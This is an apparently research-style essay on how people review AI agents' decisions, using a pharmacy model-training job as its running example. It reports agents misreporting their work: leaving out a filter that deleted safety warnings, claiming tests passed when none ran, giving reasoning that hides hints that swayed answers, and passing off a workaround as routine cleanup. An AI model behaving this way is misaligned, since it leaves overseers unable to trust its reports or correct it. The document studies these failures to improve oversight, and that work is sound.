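Suppose the agent logs 30 decisions, and the head of support would want to reverse five of them if she thought about them properly. If she accepts 80% of the 30, she reverses six. With that same approval rate, she might catch all five bad decisions, or only one on average (5 × 0.2) if she chose the six more or less at random.

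People can also feel sure of work they have hardly checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the supplied checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

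*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how anchoring and approval fatigue can weaken approval. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A log entry that gives the agent's choice and a good reason could easily have this effect. Approval fatigue occurs when people get many requests and stop paying close attention to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

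An organisation that relies on approval should therefore check how its reviewers approve proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the head of support approves 30 decisions in two minutes without changing any, the agent is effectively unsupervised.

### Thirty decisions in twenty minutes

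Suppose the pharmacy's dataset is ready, training hasn't started, and the head of support has 20 minutes to review the 30 logged decisions, an average of 40 seconds each. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people with a full log of an agent's steps took a median of 39 seconds per decision and approved about a third of the requests they should have refused.

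*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource to use where it matters most. The head of support could decide where to use hers by asking how much a decision affects what customers hear, how likely a sensible person would be to read the instruction differently, and how hard the decision would be to undo. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly cared about whether an agent's action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it.

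A simple method is to score each decision from 1 to 3 on each question and multiply the scores:

| Decision | Effect | Contestable | Hard to undo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about drowsiness only if the customer mentions driving | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Delete answers containing phrases such as "you should not" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Show 50 real customer messages to an outside company's model | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
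| Leave out questions about children's doses | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Greet customers by their first name | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

On the last question, a decision scores 1 if someone could reverse it in minutes, 2 if reversing it requires retraining the model, and 3 if nobody can reverse it. The customer messages score a 3 because the pharmacy can't take them back. It is too late to review that decision now, so the agent should ask before doing anything irreversible, however little it affects the answers.

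The agent shouldn't choose its own scores. It thought the phrase filter was a routine way to remove lectures, so it might have given the filter 1 for effect and 1 for contestability, for a total of 2, the same as the greetings. Software can instead set the effect score by counting how many of the deleted answers in the files named a danger. Several models can apply the instruction to the same examples to show how contestable a reading is, and the log entry already records how to reverse the decision.

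The head of support could then divide her 20 minutes like this:

1. She spends two minutes reading a one-line description of all 30 decisions, and moves up any that look more important than their score.
2. She spends three minutes on each of the top five, reading sample answers under the chosen reading and the rejected ones.
3. She spends the last three minutes on three decisions that the software picks at random from the other 25.

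The random picks test the ranking. If five of those 25 decisions deserved a place near the top, she has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one did, her chance of seeing it is 12%. The random picks are therefore more likely to reveal a bad ranking method than to reveal a single misplaced decision. The 22 decisions she doesn't review should stay marked as unreviewed, and she can't review any that are missing from the log.

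This order is only a reasoned guess. One participant in an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggested listing assumptions by importance, but the researchers didn't test the idea.

### Long disclosures and short ones

Reviewers may miss important details in a long disclosure. In the ordinary workspace in the Atlas study, the record included the abandoned directions, but people struggled to find them. A short disclosure could leave such details out, because the agent writing it decides what matters. The pharmacy's agent, for example, would probably have left the phrase filter out of a five-line summary.

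Hossain and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question. They split 80 people into four groups and had each person approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the full invoice data. The request looked harmless to anyone who didn't know where the file came from.

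| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the result was also compatible with no benefit. The full log covered at most 12 steps, so the experiment didn't test logs long enough to make information hard to find.

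How a summary is organised also seems to matter. In the earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Reading in a summary that the pharmacy's agent "generated, filtered and checked the data" could reassure the head of support in the same way.

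Leaving a choice out of a disclosure seems worse than burying it in a long log, where a colleague or a search program can still find it. The agent should therefore hand over the complete log with a one-page ranked summary in front, and state on that page how many decisions the summary leaves out. Hossain and colleagues warn that a summary like this becomes one more thing the reviewer has to trust. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when it is wrong.

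### Other ways to help reviewers

The head of support could review choices during the run. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user can question the step, edit it or try an alternative. The researchers compared Pista with an ordinary agent in a study of 16 people, and report that users caught errors that a later review would have missed.

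Pausing requires someone to be available, but many people delegate long jobs so they can do something else. In a preliminary study of eight people, five hesitated to edit a step because they couldn't predict what else would change. The pharmacy's agent could pause only once, before training, and show how each possible correction would change the sample answers.

Another remedy is to hide the agent's choice at first. The head of support would see two answers to a customer, pick one, and only then learn which one the agent had chosen and why. Sabouri and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar techniques made people rely less on AI, although people preferred systems that demanded less of them, even though they did worse with those systems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave testing such techniques in their own interface to future work.

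Reviewers may also improve if they learn what they missed. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues dealt with 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of the gain.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes testing a reviewer's attention by planting harmless mistakes among the agent's proposals. The software blocks these mistakes before they take effect. The pharmacy could add a fake log entry recording that the agent had removed every warning about alcohol. If the head of support approved it, her other approvals would be worth rechecking.

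Catching a planted mistake might also make the reviewer more alert, though perhaps not for long. In the programming study, participants dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, the software should place the planted mistake directly before the decisions with the highest scores.

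## Measuring how complete the disclosures are

Even a reviewer who catches every planted mistake can judge only the decisions in the log, and the head of support also needs to know how many are missing. Completeness is the share of the agent's consequential interpretation choices that its disclosure includes. Measuring it requires a list of all those choices, and the agent's own log can't serve as that list because it may omit the same ones.

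### Three ways to list the choices

A person or a language model can extract the choices from the code and data. In the pharmacy's files, they could find the phrase filter, the generator prompt and the mix of topics, and note each point where another reading of the instruction would have produced different files. This works on any real job, but the reader has to recognise that a choice was made. Some choices also leave little trace in the files. For example, if the agent never thought of children's doses, no line of code shows that it left them out.

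In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well software does a similar job. They ran AI agents on 100 research tasks and had experts label the kinds of failure in 50 of the runs. A judging agent that could open the code, logs and data files found 80.7% of what the experts had labelled. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5%. Even with all the files, an automated search may miss about a fifth of what experts would find.

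Researchers can also plant ambiguities by starting from a complete instruction, blurring or removing a detail, and recording what they changed, as Huang and colleagues did in AM-Bench. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) deleted words such as "black" or "leather" from shopping requests, labelled each request as complete or incomplete, and used the labels to score whether agents asked for clarification. The same labels could show whether an agent that goes ahead discloses what it assumed. The disclosure score would cover only the planted ambiguities, though, and the agent will also make choices that the researchers didn't plan.

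Finally, someone can run the same job many times and see where the results diverge. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents analyse three datasets in nearly 5,000 runs, with the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate fixed for each dataset. On a question about television news and political views, some valid runs found a positive effect and others a negative one. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to choices such as which other variables to control for and how to combine survey years, though some of the spread came from attitudes they had written into the prompts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also uses repeated runs to sample and log plausible ways of analysing a dataset.

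Comparing runs can reveal choices that nobody thought to look for, but not a choice that every agent makes the same way. If ten agents all delete the safety warnings, the ten models will look alike. Reading the files from one run would reveal the deletion, so the pharmacy has reason to use both methods.

### Recall, precision and the effect on behaviour

With a list of choices, an operator can calculate two standard measures:

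recall = choices made and disclosed / all choices made

precision = choices made and disclosed / all choices that the disclosure claims

Suppose the pharmacy runs a second job, and someone finds 25 interpretation choices in the files. The agent's disclosure has 20 entries, and 16 of them match one of those choices. Recall is 16/25, or 64%, and precision is 16/20, or 80%. The other four entries describe things the agent didn't do. For example, the agent might claim that it simplified every answer for older customers when the files contain no such change. Precision matters because an agent could otherwise raise its recall by claiming every choice it can think of.

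Recall counts a rule about greetings as much as a filter that removes safety warnings. Weighted recall corrects for this:

weighted recall = Σ *wᵢdᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is 1 if the agent disclosed choice *i* and 0 if it didn't, and *wᵢ* is the choice's effect on behaviour. One possible weight is how many answers to 100 test questions would change if the agent had taken the other reading.

| | Number of choices | Combined weight |
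|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 16 | 30 |
| Undisclosed phrase filter | 1 | 35 |
| Other undisclosed choices | 8 | 10 |

Weighted recall is 30/75, or 40%. If the agent had disclosed the filter and left out a greeting rule with a weight of 1, recall would still be 64%, but weighted recall would be 64/75, or 85%.

Measuring exact weights would take 75 hours, because it requires reversing each of the 25 choices in turn and retraining for three hours each time. The effects may also overlap. If the filter and the grader both remove warnings, reversing only one might change very little, so both would seem harmless. Counting the training examples that each choice altered is a faster approximation.

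Measured recall also depends on how complete the list of choices is. If the search missed five more choices and the agent disclosed none of them, the true recall is 16/30, or 53%. Undisclosed choices are probably harder to find than disclosed ones, because the searcher can't use the report to locate them. Recall measured against an extracted list will therefore tend to overstate how complete a disclosure is.

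### Choices missing from data analyses

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, measured completeness by extraction. Their software takes an analysis script and the report that accompanies it, and works in three steps:

1. A language model divides up the script so that every line belongs either to a decision or to a category such as loading files or drawing plots.
2. It divides the report into claims.
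3. It links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it.

A decision with no linked claim counts as silent. If the code and a linked claim describe the decision differently, Balaji and colleagues call the discrepancy a misalignment.

They applied this to analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced 204 of the analyses for Bertran and colleagues, and human teams had produced the other 19 in an earlier study. The software found 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis.

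| | AI reports | Human reports |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that the text alone reveals (recall) | 64% | 53% |
| Agreement with the code when the text mentions a decision | 92% | 85% |

Only about 7–9% of decisions were silent, although the 64% revealed in the first row would suggest that 36% were missing. The two figures appear to measure different things. For recall, Balaji and colleagues checked how many of the decisions in the code were visible in the text alone. To find silent decisions, a model that already has the code looks for any claim that matches each decision, which is a much easier test to pass. For example, "we adjusted for player characteristics" matches the line of code that lists the characteristics, but someone with only the sentence can't tell which ones they were.

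If that is right, over a quarter of the decisions in the AI reports came with some claim, but not enough detail for a reader to recover them. The pharmacy agent's line "removed preachy examples" would be one such claim, since only a reader with the filtering script could tell what it covered. The 64% is therefore closer to what she needs to know.

The result is also disappointing because Bertran and colleagues had told the agents in their prompts to document all their methodological choices. The human reports did worse, but that comparison is weak because it involves only 19 teams and, as Balaji and colleagues note, the software recovered one group's decisions more reliably than the other's.

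The figure for silent decisions is less certain than the others. It roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues switched the reading model from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, and they haven't established which model is more accurate. An operator who tracks silent decisions over time should keep using the same reading model, because switching models could look like a change in the agent's honesty.

They also estimated which choices mattered by fitting a statistical model that predicted each AI analysis's conclusion from its choices. The method used to estimate standard errors, which express how uncertain a result is, most influenced whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. But the choices together predicted only about 29% of the variation in conclusions and 8% of the variation in effect size, and nobody had assigned them at random. Weights from comparing runs are therefore rough, though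 they need no extra retraining for each choice.

### Choices that don't fit the form

An operator who scores a disclosure against a fixed checklist, such as the questions on the pharmacy's datasheet, can miss choices that matter. Bertran and colleagues sorted the choices in their agents' analyses into a fixed list of 21 categories. Balaji and colleagues report that a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from 207 of those analyses fitted none of the categories. The missing choices weren't all rare, since more than half of the analyses faced some of them. Bertran and colleagues also gave an example in which a choice outside the list changed the conclusion.

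An agent could therefore fill in every field of a form and still leave out a third of its choices. If the pharmacy's checklist covers sources, filters and tone, for example, the agent can complete it without disclosing that it wrote every customer question in polite, complete sentences. The trained model might then miss the danger when a customer types "wine w codeine ok??".

Bertran and colleagues also tried a test that needs no list. They gave fresh agents one human team's published description of its red-card analysis and let them fill in any details it left out. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the gaps in the description made little difference.

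The pharmacy could give its agent's disclosure, without the files, to five new agents and have each repeat the job. This test would take 15 hours. If the number of answers that name the danger ranges from 60 to 95 out of 100 across the five resulting models, the disclosure leaves out something important. Close agreement would be less informative, because the new agents might have filled a gap with the same unstated assumption as the original agent.

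### Why a mention is often not enough

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports. For each of 37 real software problems, a coding agent investigated, wrote a fix, ran tests and assessed the remaining risks, reporting to the user after every stage. A language model turned facts from the full record of the work into questions, 4,799 of which were usable. The same model then tried to answer the questions from different parts of the record.

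| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked the questions, so they could supply nearly all of the information but hadn't put it in their reports. The reports were also incomplete in the 30 jobs that ended with a working fix. At the last stage of those jobs, readers of the reports scored 57.1%, while readers of the full record scored 91.9%.

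The head of support could therefore learn a lot by asking the agent, provided she knows what to ask. She has no reason to ask about a phrase filter she has never heard of. A few standard questions would help, such as "What did you delete, and what was in it?" She should ask them while the agent still has its working record, and check the answers against the files.

The reports did mention many of the facts that readers couldn't recover. Two people examined a sample of 195 such facts. One estimated that 55% of the shortfall came from facts that a report mentioned without enough detail and 42% from facts it didn't mention. The other estimated 59% and 34%. One report stated that the agent had tested its fix with a fake version of a database program, but didn't explain that the agent had written two scripts or what each one checked.

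A mention tells readers that something happened, but often not what the agent decided or what resulted. For 99 facts of this kind, Xu and colleagues found that adding another mention made no measurable difference to readers' scores, while adding evidence from the record raised them by 19 points. The researchers could see the answers when they chose that evidence, so evidence chosen by an agent without the answers would probably raise scores less.

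The pharmacy's agent might write "I filtered the answers for tone", which is true but too vague to use. With one more line, it could write "I deleted every answer containing 'you should not', including 120 that named a danger", and the head of support could tell from that what the model had lost.

Better reports needn't be longer. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports at about the same total length, and readers' scores rose by about eight points. Asking the model to target the kinds of fact that usually went missing made no detectable difference compared with asking it to simply write a natural report. The gain shows that the original reports used their space poorly, but the rewriting model had the full record to work from, so agents may not write better reports unaided.

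Decisions, rejected options and assumptions together made up only about 9% of the shortfall, so the 52.0% doesn't estimate how many interpretation choices a report discloses. But some of the missing facts were important. On 125 sampled questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor, readers of the reports scored 55.3%, compared with 91.4% for readers of the full record.

### One action in eleven

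Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's closing message with the log of its actions, such as opening a file or running a command. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. They also had a model read only the message and list the kinds of action behind it. The list matched the log with an average score of 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

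These low figures aren't alarming in themselves. A typical session had 59 actions and a message with four claims. Many actions involve no choice about what the instruction means, and a single action can involve several such choices.

More worryingly, short reports gave readers no useful warning. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the message left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more closely the steps in its message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. In the pharmacy's case, a closing message based on the approved plan could easily leave out a filter that the agent added later.

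The same work provides some evidence on precision. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims against the logs by hand after simple matching rules couldn't settle them, and found support for only 36. In one message, the agent stated that all tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. These were the harder claims to check, so the result isn't an error rate for reports in general.

A language model had accepted 66 of the same 99 claims, so anyone who uses a model to score disclosures should check a sample by hand.

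### An experiment for post-training

All these measurements concern data analysis, scientific research or coding. No published study yet seems to measure how completely agents disclose their interpretation choices when they post-train a language model. In Ambig-DS, which is probably the nearest result, agents hardly ever told the user that a decoy column had made the task ambiguous. This suggests recall could be very low for ambiguities the agent has no reason to mention, but ambiguity about a column is weak evidence of how agents would handle a vague word like "preachy".

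Someone could run a planted-ambiguity experiment on the pharmacy's job. The researchers would first write a complete instruction that settles six points:

- whether safety warnings stay
- whether comments on habits go
- whether the model should refuse less often
- who gets the drowsiness warning
- how long a warning may be
- how the model greets customers

For each run, they would choose three of the six at random and either make them vague or remove them. They should do some of each, because an agent may notice a vague word but not a missing sentence. Forty runs would give 120 planted ambiguities and take 120 hours at three hours a run.

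The researchers would then find out how the agent had settled each point, using the training data and 20 test questions to the finished model. To score the disclosure, they would give it to readers who can't see the files and ask them to predict the model's answers. This would separate a bare mention from a useful disclosure:

| What the disclosure states about warnings | Mentions the point | States the reading | Lets a reader predict the answers |
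|---|---|---|---|
| "I adjusted the safety wording." | Yes | No | No |
| "I took 'less preachy' to include shorter warnings." | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| "The model will advise against wine with opioids but won't say that the mix can kill." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some readers would guess correctly without any disclosure, so a second group should make predictions from the instruction alone. The difference in accuracy between the groups would show how much the disclosure added. The three points that the instruction still settles would help measure precision, because any entry that presents one of them as the agent's own choice is false.

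If agents disclosed 64% of the 120 planted ambiguities, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, or somewhat more because ambiguities in the same run aren't independent. That is precise enough to tell good disclosure from poor, but not to rank two similar agents. The planted ambiguities would need changing if developers began to reward agents for finding them.

The complete instruction will probably contain ambiguities that its writers overlooked. To find them, the researchers could run it unchanged ten times and compare the ten models. If half of the models recommend seeing a doctor in almost every answer and half hardly ever do, the instruction also left open how often to recommend it, and the researchers could check whether any of the ten disclosures mentioned this.

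## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An agent could disclose all of those planted ambiguities and still mislead the head of support about why it resolved them as it did. In each log entry, the agent states what it did and why. She can check a statement of what it did, such as "I gave a drowsiness warning only to customers who mention driving," against the generator prompt and the 180 answers. But no file can confirm that a stated reason, such as "A warning in every answer would sound preachy," is what led to the choice. A disclosure is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the choice.

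She doesn't need the reason to correct those 180 answers, but she will probably use it to guess what the agent did in places she hasn't looked. If the agent was worried about sounding preachy, it probably trimmed minor warnings elsewhere and left the serious ones alone. If it had instead read a sales memo in the pharmacy's shared folder about customers abandoning orders when they see warnings about hay-fever tablets, the memo could have affected the warnings for every product that sells well.

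### People who explain choices they didn't make

People often give sincere reasons that can't be right. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, summarises two experiments that show this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by describing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made.

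Psychologists call it confabulation when someone gives a false explanation and believes it. As *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out, patients who do this aren't lying. A false reason in an agent's log is likewise weak evidence that the agent meant to deceive.

Wu repeated the swap with the kind of judgement that preference training depends on. Fifty people each read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. In 200 cases, the next page presented the rejected answer as the person's own choice and asked them to justify it. People missed 91% of these swaps, although the two answers weren't shown side by side, which made the swaps hard to notice. The agent should therefore treat the head of support's reasons with some caution too. If she picks the short answer about wine and says she likes its tone, the agent should trust her choice more than her explanation.

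Language models can make the same mistake. Wu had 15 models choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the error, and the other six accepted it in 4–33% of cases. In this test, the models could still see their earlier reasoning. When they could see only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the error rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six of the models still caught nearly every error. An agent is in a similar position when its software has condensed the early part of a long job.

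*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers put a randomly sampled choice in the model's history. The model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases, and its explanations also fit the choice. When the history contained both a choice and a reason, the model gave that reason. This result also supports writing the log during the run, although a reason recorded then can still be false.

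### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can omit an important influence on the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed it without mentioning it. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks.

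Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reviews this work and reports a much larger test of 12 open models. It works like this:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, the test counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to their size. It also depended on the hint:

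| What the hint claimed | Share of switches where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules most often and ordinary social influences least often. For the pharmacy, this suggests that an agent might mention a leaked test file but not mention sticking to its own earlier plan or deferring to a senior colleague's note.

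The percentages depend heavily on the method. Judging the same cases differently gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. In 2025, Chen and others (not the team that tested automated researchers) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Chen and others also found that models trained to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

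The head of support reads the agent's report, not its reasoning, so another of Young's results matters more to her. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers. Young takes the gap to mean that models suppress what they know. That may be too strong, because a multiple-choice answer doesn't need much explanation. But an agent that writes a short report may leave out its influences for the same reason.

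### What OpenAI reports about its own models

OpenAI looks for misbehaviour in models' chains of thought, so it measures how well a second model can detect it there, a property it calls monitorability. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that they measure this instead of faithfulness because they regard complete faithfulness as too strict a standard, and perhaps impossible to measure. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then incomplete, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it.

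The newest results are mixed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has less monitorable reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its reasoning is shorter and sometimes empty or nearly empty. In two of the tests, one on health questions, Astra was harder to monitor even when it reasoned at length. A change the testers had inserted affected its answers, but its reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale". On the health questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the inserted change more often than Sol's did.

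OpenAI also describes coding tasks in which Astra got around a constraint and presented the workaround as routine code cleanup. The company says this wasn't necessarily deliberate. Its summary, *Safety overview* (2026), concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. An operator who hires an agent for one job has even more reason to look for such methods, because she knows much less about the model than its developer does.

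### Sound analyses that followed an assigned belief

A reason can be respectable, and even correct, without being what tipped the choice. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* gives the clearest demonstration. The researchers chose four questions on which scientists disagree:

- whether immigration reduces public support for welfare
- whether coffee is good for health
- whether social media harms teenagers' mental health
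- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight

For each question, they gave every agent the same dataset and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The prompts differed in one short paragraph that gave the agent one of two opposing beliefs, such as that immigration is broadly beneficial or that it strains public services. No prompt asked for a particular result. Twenty agents per belief worked on each question, producing 160 reports in total. Every agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

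The conclusions followed the assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which should have removed any real relationship. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, though the gap was less than half as large.

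Most of the reports passed review. A different AI system checked all 160 for serious errors in method and passed 137 (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each analysis in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so the 78% is a rough figure. The AI reviewer passed the two sides at similar rates, and the gaps between them remained when the researchers counted only the reports that had passed.

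Because the software had logged every attempt, the researchers could see when the results became slanted. Agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, then explored in different directions. Measuring immigration by the number of foreign-born residents tended to give a negative effect, and measuring it by yearly arrivals tended to give a positive one. Agents with the pro-immigration belief used yearly arrivals more often. The gap between the two groups' results grew over the ten rounds and widened again when agents selected a main finding that suited their belief better than the average result from the last round.

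The agents' notes show how reasonable a choice influenced by belief can look. Two agents with opposing beliefs got similar negative results from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent reported them as a consistent pattern. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries were probably distorting the results, and added controls for them. That concern is legitimate, so a reviewer would have no grounds to object. The belief's influence is visible only when the two agents are compared, because the other agent saw similar results and had no such concern.

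These prompts were forceful, however, instructing agents to recall their perspective before every round and to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* cites two earlier studies in which milder framing shifted results only modestly. A memo that an agent happens to read in a folder may have a much weaker effect than an assigned belief.

### The m-value and the agentic bootstrap

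The researchers also propose a way to tell how unusual a reported result is. The familiar *p*-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result this extreme. Their *m*-value, short for multiverse value, keeps the data fixed and asks how often another sound analysis would. For a reported result *t*:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*) and (share with a result ≥ *t*)

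A result in the middle of the range has an *m*-value near 1. A value below 0.05 puts it among the most extreme 5%.

Calculating this requires a large collection of sound analyses, which the researchers generate with a procedure called the agentic bootstrap. A language model writes opposing beliefs and a neutral version. Many agents analyse the data under each one and log every statistical model they try, and reviewing agents then discard analyses with serious errors. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100.

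The researchers then applied it to 897 analyses by human teams. If the teams had chosen at random from the same range, 5% of their results would have had an *m*-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One analysis found a negative effect so strong that chance in the data could hardly explain it, but its *m*-value was 0.03 because few other sound analyses found a similar effect.

A low *m*-value doesn't show that a result is wrong or that anyone chose it for a bad reason. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of method the agents hadn't tried, and some of those may have been better. The value also depends on which agents and prompts produced the collection, although a second agent system agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 cutoff.

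### Did the sales memo matter?

The experiments with hints and beliefs share a method that the pharmacy can borrow: change the suspected cause and see whether the choice changes. The agent decides who gets the drowsiness warning when it writes the generator prompt, so each test run can stop there, after perhaps ten minutes. Guan and colleagues use 30 runs with the suspected cause and 30 without it. The results for the memo might look like this:

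| | With the memo | Without the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 30 |
| Runs that warn only customers who mention driving | 24 | 12 |
| Log entries in those runs that mention the memo | 2 | 0 |

The effect of the memo is the difference between the two shares:

effect = 24/30 − 12/30 = 0.4

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.12

The effect is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) warns that a model might have produced the same outcome without the inserted cause, and the agent made the same choice in 12 of the 30 runs without the memo. The memo therefore accounts for only about 12 of the 24 runs in which the agent saw it and made that choice. If the entries were faithful, about 12 or more should mention the memo, but only two do. The head of support can conclude that the agent's entries tend to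 leave out the memo's influence, but not that the memo decided the choice in her original run.

She can test the stated reason in the same way. If a worry about preachiness limited the warning, removing "less preachy" from the instruction, along with the rules that came from it, should lead more runs to warn everyone. If nothing changes, the reason may have been irrelevant, or the memo alone may have been enough to produce the same choice, so she should run the test both with and without the memo.

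Testing many candidates will produce false alarms. Guan and colleagues count an effect only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a cutoff that a harmless file would exceed by chance about 2.5% of the time. If the pharmacy tests 20 harmless files, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) that at least one will exceed it. To address this, they use some of the runs to select candidates and the rest to measure the effect. When they applied this method to an earlier OpenAI result, an apparent drop in monitorability turned out to be noise.

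### When nobody suspects a cause

Even if the head of support doesn't know the memo exists, she can have the job repeated, as in the agentic bootstrap, and look for unusual choices. Suppose 50 new agents each get her instruction and the approved rules. Some also get a paragraph claiming that warnings annoy customers, some get one claiming that missing warnings cause deaths, and the rest get neither. Each agent stops once it has a dataset, and a reviewer discards any dataset that breaks the rules.

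In the original dataset, 12% of the answers name a danger. If all 50 new datasets pass review and only one has a share that low, the *m*-value is 2 × 1/50 = 0.04. She then knows that the original agent kept unusually few warnings, and she can look for the cause. Like any comparison of runs, the test would miss a slant that all the agents share. It could also flag a good decision, such as one based on customer complaints that the new agents never saw.

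A second agent can also test a reason by trying to predict choices from it. It reads the first agent's stated reason, such as "A drowsy driver can kill someone, but a warning in every answer would sound preachy", and predicts what the first agent will do with 20 new questions. As in the planted-ambiguity experiment, a third agent makes the same predictions without seeing the reason. The reason helps predict the first agent's choices if the second agent gets 18 right and the third gets 13, but not if both get 17.

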